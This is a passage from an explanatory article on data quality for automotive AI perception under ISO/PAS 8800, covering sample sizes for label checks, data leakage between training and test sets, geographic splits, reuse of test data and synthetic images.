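Similar arithmetic applies to labels. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that chance falls below 5% when n reaches 299. A reviewer who checks 299 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. If the reviewer finds one mistake, the sample must be at least 473 labels to support the same claim. Hawkins specifies random sampling for the boxes but gives neither a sample size nor a tolerable error rate, so the example does not show how good the labels are.

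Checking a sample of 299 labels takes little work for a dataset of 52,000 images, but it supports only a modest claim. With one label per image, an error rate just under 1% would still allow more than 500 mistakes, and these may be concentrated in the difficult cases. If heavily obscured signs make up 2% of the labels, a random sample of 299 would include about six of them, far too few to judge the label quality of that group. The same assurance for obscured signs requires about 299 labels from that group alone. Sampling each of the 43 classes this way would take up to 12,857 labels, roughly a quarter of the dataset.

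The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every mistake. If the reviewer catches 80% of them, the supported claim is an error rate below about 1.25%, not 1%. If the annotators and the reviewer learned the same mistaken rule, such as boxing only the visible part of a sign, the reviewer will miss the resulting errors however large the sample is.

Missing labels are harder to find because sampling existing boxes cannot reveal them. The reviewer has to sample whole images and search them for unlabelled signs. Missing labels matter especially in test data, where annotators and detectors may overlook the same faint signs. If the annotators missed 2% of stop signs and the detector misses those too, a measured detection rate of 95% corresponds to a true rate of 0.98 × 95%, or 93.1%. The detector could therefore pass the test without meeting its safety requirement.

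Abbaspour and colleagues describe an automatic check that locates annotation errors for correction, using SAM, the forerunner of SAM2, and OpenCLIP, which matches images with text. Reviewers are likely to find more mistakes per hour if they look at the labels it flags. Those labels are not a random sample, though, so the team still needs one to estimate how many errors remain.

### Who sets the limits

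The specification leaves it to the developer to choose values such as the 1% and the 95% confidence in these calculations. CRI's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster, criticizes current international standards on automotive AI safety for containing only general principles and guidelines, without detailed rules for putting them into practice, particularly in automated driving.

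According to ISO's introduction, AI applications vary too much for common limits. Limits can differ even within one detector, where a 1% error rate might be tolerable for labels on distant parked cars but far too high for labels on children near a crossing. Meeting a numerical limit can also give false confidence. One example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues is a real-world test dataset of at least 2,200 frames. If those frames were independent and the detector made no errors on them, they would support an error rate below about 0.14% at 95% confidence. The same number of frames from a few drives would support a much weaker claim.

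The reply is a convincing argument against universal numbers, but it does not justify having no rule for choosing them. Without fixing the values itself, a standard could require each developer to state a tolerable error rate, a confidence level and a sampling method, and to derive them from the safety requirements. An assessor could then at least see when a developer had judged a dataset accurate after checking only 50 labels.

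ISO/IEC 5259, a general series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, already provides part of the material for this. Part 2 defines measures for characteristics such as completeness, balance and representativeness. Carmakers and their suppliers could use these measures to calculate data quality in the same way, but the safety limits would still have to come from elsewhere. Part 4 sets out a process framework for data quality. In *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, 付 (2026) quotes Fan Kefeng, a Chinese standards official, as saying that EU bodies have adopted Part 4 as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance.

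According to Li Bo of the Chinese research institute for automotive standards, the project that CRI reported in September 2026 mainly aims to establish quantitative indicators of AI safety for cars, along with risk controls from safety analysis to monitoring in operation. Chinese and US experts lead the project jointly, with participants from countries including Germany, France and Japan. The planned standard would also use an analysis of how AI fails to set specific requirements for system architecture, model design, hardware and dataset development.

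CRI gives no ISO number and does not mention ISO/PAS 8800. The closest match by title is ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, planned as ISO/TR 25026, which the working group behind ISO/PAS 8800 began on 2 June 2026. A technical report (TR) informs readers but sets no requirements, so it fits CRI's description poorly. The project could instead become one of the later, more detailed parts of the ISO 8800 series, but nothing published so far connects the two. Also on 2 June, the working group began ISO/TR 25016, on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases, which may include more worked examples like Hawkins's.

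Li mentions a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would then have to divide among AI subsystems and scenarios. As a rough example, suppose missed stop signs may account for at most a tenth of these incidents and the car meets five stop signs an hour. It could then miss at most one sign in 500,000, and showing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million independent encounters without a miss. A test dataset of that size is unrealistic for most developers, so much of the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a map or a second sensor that catches what the camera misses. The planned standard also covers such redundancy.

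## Keeping training, validation and test data apart

These sample sizes all assume that the test images are new to the model. If the model was trained on them, or on almost identical pictures, a good result may only show that it has memorised those images. Developers therefore divide their data into three datasets.

The model learns from the training dataset. Developers use the validation dataset to compare versions of the model and to tune settings such as how long training lasts. A model that keeps improving on training images while getting worse on validation images is overfitting, or learning details of particular images that do not carry over to others. The test dataset is for judging the finished model, and Abbaspour and colleagues use it only for that.

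If validation images get into the training data, validation no longer reveals overfitting. If developers choose a model by its test results, they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose 20 candidate models each find 94% of signs and are all tested on the same 1,000 independent images. If their errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 95.4%, above a 95% requirement that none of the models meets. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 general benchmark datasets, found that picking a configuration by its test results raised the AUC by about 0.04, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

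The names are easy to confuse. Dataset validation, the check that data suits its intended use, applies to all three datasets, including the validation dataset. Hawkins uses different names in the traffic-sign example, matching those in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), where "development data" covers both training and validation data.

| Purpose | Usual name | Name in the traffic-sign example |
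|---|---|---|
| Fit the model | Training dataset | Development data |
| Tune its settings | Validation dataset | Development data |
| Choose between candidate models | Validation dataset | Internal test data |
| Judge the chosen model | Test dataset | Verification data |

The team trains many candidate models, uses the internal test data to find the ones that meet the requirements, and picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. Because the team uses this data to choose the model, it is not a test dataset in the usual sense, and the chosen model's score on it is likely to be slightly too high. The team therefore still needs the verification data.

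### Why a random split fails

Independence means that no information leaks between datasets through shared sources or collection methods. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of general recommendations for machine learning, defines it more strictly, so that nobody could predict the data in one dataset by looking at another. No driving data could literally satisfy this definition, because stop signs look much the same everywhere and a detector relies on that. Similarities between datasets are harmful when the car will not encounter them in service. Testing a car on streets from its training data may be fair if it is a robotaxi that passes the same junctions every day in a few districts, but not if it is a model sold across a continent.

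Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. All six who prepared data or built models had encountered leakage, usually because of how someone had split the data. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. With video, this hardly separates the data, because each validation frame has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one adjacent frame, recorded a thirtieth of a second earlier or later, in the training data. One approach to a stop sign can produce about 170 frames, so practically every sign would appear in both datasets.

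The simplest remedy is to put all the frames from a drive in the same set. *FLINT* (2026), which presents a system that judges which ground a vehicle can cross, does this with 104,083 frames from 49 drives, putting 85% of the drives into training and the rest into validation. But two drives can follow the same street, so that street can appear in both sets. Splitting by time, for instance by training on spring data and testing on autumn data, has the same weakness. Splitting by place avoids this, and a team can combine all three methods.

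Abbaspour and colleagues suggest temporal splits or stratified random sampling, which keeps the mix of classes and conditions similar in each dataset. For video, sampling should select whole drives instead of single frames. This makes rare conditions harder to distribute, since a team with only two rainy drives cannot have rain in all three datasets.

The engineers who had encountered leakage in industry said that colleagues caught it in pilot projects, well before production. One system designer did not consider leakage at all, reasoning that it arises only during implementation. This could be a problem under ISO/PAS 8800, because the rule for splitting the data belongs in the dataset requirements, which the team writes before implementation. Another participant wanted a standard for splitting data. The specification names independence as a property, but neither Hawkins nor Abbaspour and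 colleagues report any rule in it for how to split the data, such as a minimum distance between training and test locations.

### Finding images that leaked

*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from Volvo Cars and three universities, measured how much leakage can inflate a detector's test score. The researchers used Cirrus, a set of 6,285 road images in seven sequences from different locations. They trained on five sequences and tested on the other two, which contained 1,790 images. Then they copied test images into the training data in steps of 10%, removing the same number of training images each time. Mean average precision rose from 0.486 without leakage to 0.595 at the first step, and to 0.835 once the detector had trained on every test image.

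The researchers turned this into a check in which a team deliberately leaks test images into the training data. If the score rises by 5% or less at either of the first two steps, the original split probably leaked already. They tried the check on KITTI, whose labelled images they divided 70/30 themselves. The score started at 0.852 and rose by only 0.5% and then 1.2%, small enough to suggest a leak. But this dataset could hardly have passed, because two rises of 5% would have taken the score to 0.939, and the detector reached only 0.921 with all the test images in its training data. An easy test set could also produce small rises without any leak.

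Their image comparison, which uses perceptual hashes, is more convincing. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that changes little when someone resizes a picture or adjusts its colours, so the number of differing bits shows how alike two pictures are. The researchers counted pairs with up to 10 differing bits as similar and found 47 such pairs between training and test data in Cirrus and more than 27,000 in KITTI. In 851 of the KITTI pairs, the hashes were identical. This shows that their own split of KITTI leaked. Other teams may have split the images differently, so the result does not support the researchers' suggestion that every study using KITTI has the same problem.

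Hashing also misses some leakage. One of the engineers interviewed in 2026 had found recordings that showed the same place from opposite directions, so the images looked different. Some of the engineers therefore group images by GPS position as well.

### Streets the model has seen before

Having the same streets in training and test data matters most when a model is learning to detect fixed features of the road. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied models that map nearby lane lines, road edges and crossings from a car's sensor data. Two datasets common in this work, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, were split by time, which is a reasonable way to keep the same moving car out of both training and test data. But the recording vehicles kept returning to the same roads. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a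 training sample, compared with 45% and 42% in Argoverse 2.

The researchers then split both datasets by place. The score of one leading model, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. When they held back whole cities, it averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. Another experiment suggests that memorisation was the cause. Training on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised the score by up to 24.9 points under the original split, but by at most 0.7 under the geographic one.

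Better models have not closed the gap. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial images to the car's own sensors, scores 84.4 on the original nuScenes split and 54.7 on a geographic one. Researchers have changed their practice, though. *MapLightning* (2026) uses a geographic split by default for maps but keeps the original split for object detection, on the grounds that overlap matters less for things that move. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset designed with geographically separate splits and withholds the maps for its test areas. Traffic signs stay in place, as lane lines do, so a sign detector probably needs a geographic split too.

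Memorised places can also affect how a car plans its path. NAVSIM is a standard benchmark for models that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model once on the original split and once on a geographic split, then compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. Using the same test scenes for both versions improves on the map studies, in which the test scenes changed along with the training data.

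The three models that use sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 after training on the geographic split. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. DiffusionDrive, which had the largest drop, scored 6.9 points lower where one of the original training drives had passed and only 0.7 lower elsewhere. The share of scenes in which it scored zero, for example because its planned path left the road, rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

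Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) concluded in *Driving on Memory* that models were not overfitting to locations. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop in one model's score on a version of the benchmark that includes artificially shifted viewpoints. When Poh and colleagues repeated this on recorded scenes with two other models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Both results could be right if the shifted viewpoints make memorising a place less useful. The second result is more relevant to a developer who tests on recorded images.

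The same Bosch-led team also gave a planner stored features from earlier drives in place of its camera images. Even with no information about the traffic around it, the planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras. A team can therefore separate its data properly and still have a test that barely measures how the car reacts to other road users.

### Verification data for the traffic-sign detector

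Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images of each class for internal testing, but does not specify whether all frames of one physical sign stay together. If the team picked frames at random, neighbouring frames of the same sign would end up in both the training data and the internal test data. The model also starts from a network used earlier in an autonomous truck. If that network's training data included any of the signs in the verification data, information could leak through it even though the new datasets are separate. A developer who reuses a network should check what data it was trained on.

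People outside the development team create the verification dataset. According to the AMLAS guidance, they should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they should hide the data from the developers. Otherwise the developers might correct the model's response to one foggy picture without improving how the model performs in fog. The separation should increase with the risk, and may mean using different teams or organisations.

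Hawkins wants balanced classes only in the development data, where they help the model learn rare signs. The example doesn't state why verification data should differ, but the reason follows from the purpose of verification. The verification team adds images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations that trouble human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Equal numbers per class would also provide too little evidence about signs that are dangerous to miss. With 4,300 images split equally among 43 classes, there would be 100 stop signs, and a measured detection rate of 95% would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With 1,000 stop signs, the margin would be about 1.4 points. As with the staged scenes, the overall average will not match performance on the road.

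The team considers fog especially difficult for the vehicle's camera, so it adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to images. The chosen model keeps the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins does not convert that level into metres of visibility or into the example's own fog categories of low, medium and high, so readers cannot tell whether the model meets its requirement in high fog, or whether it meets Hawkins's aim of seeing stop signs in fog as well as a competent driver. Hawkins suggests that if the model falls short, the team could limit the system to a certain level of fog.

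### Using the same test again

Models often fail their first test, and models in cars already on the road need retraining. Each time, the team has to decide whether it can use the same test dataset again. In the earlier example, a detector had to process 59 independent images without a miss, and a detector with a true detection rate below 95% had at most a 5% chance of passing. If a team submits ten such inadequate versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40% (1 − 0.95^10). With 104 images, each version's chance falls below 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes stays below 5%.

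This works even if the team uses the same 104 images every time, provided that the developers learn only that a version failed. If they know which images it missed, they can fix only those cases. In practice, they need some explanation to improve the model, and the *Dataset Definition Standard* has the test team decide how much to reveal. For example, the testers might report that the model is weak in fog without sharing the foggy images. Each hint weakens the guarantee, so after several rounds the team needs new test data and can move the old images into training.

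Several of the engineers interviewed in 2026 recommended preserving a dataset for evaluation. One warned that constantly re-splitting the data eventually leaves no valid test data. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a lifecycle that allows for repetition, so the question of reusing test data is bound to arise. However, Hawkins's example covers only one iteration, and Abbaspour and colleagues set no limit on how often a team may use a test dataset.

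### Synthetic images from shared sources

When the verification team in Hawkins's example cannot obtain real pictures of a difficult combination, it alters existing ones. Hawkins does not specify which dataset the originals come from. If an original comes from the training data and shows a stop sign outside a particular shop, its foggy copy in the verification data shows the same sign and shop. The detector may then recognise the scene despite the fog. Perceptual hashing might not flag the copy, because heavy fog changes the picture considerably.

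The *Dataset Definition Standard* requires altered images to stay in the same dataset as their originals. A team can follow this rule by splitting the real images before altering them, and by recording each image's source. These records would also help with traceability.

The rule does not cover using the same tool to generate both training and verification images. If one AI tool adds rain to both sets, the detector may learn that tool's version of rain and do worse in real rain. Independence under ISO/PAS 8800 extends to collection methods, which could reasonably include the software that makes the images, but neither Hawkins nor Abbaspour and colleagues discuss this case. Abbaspour and colleagues add simulated shadows to test data without requiring a different simulator from the one used for training. A second tool would reduce the risk, but both tools could leave out the same features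 of real rain, so the verification data should also include some images of real rain.
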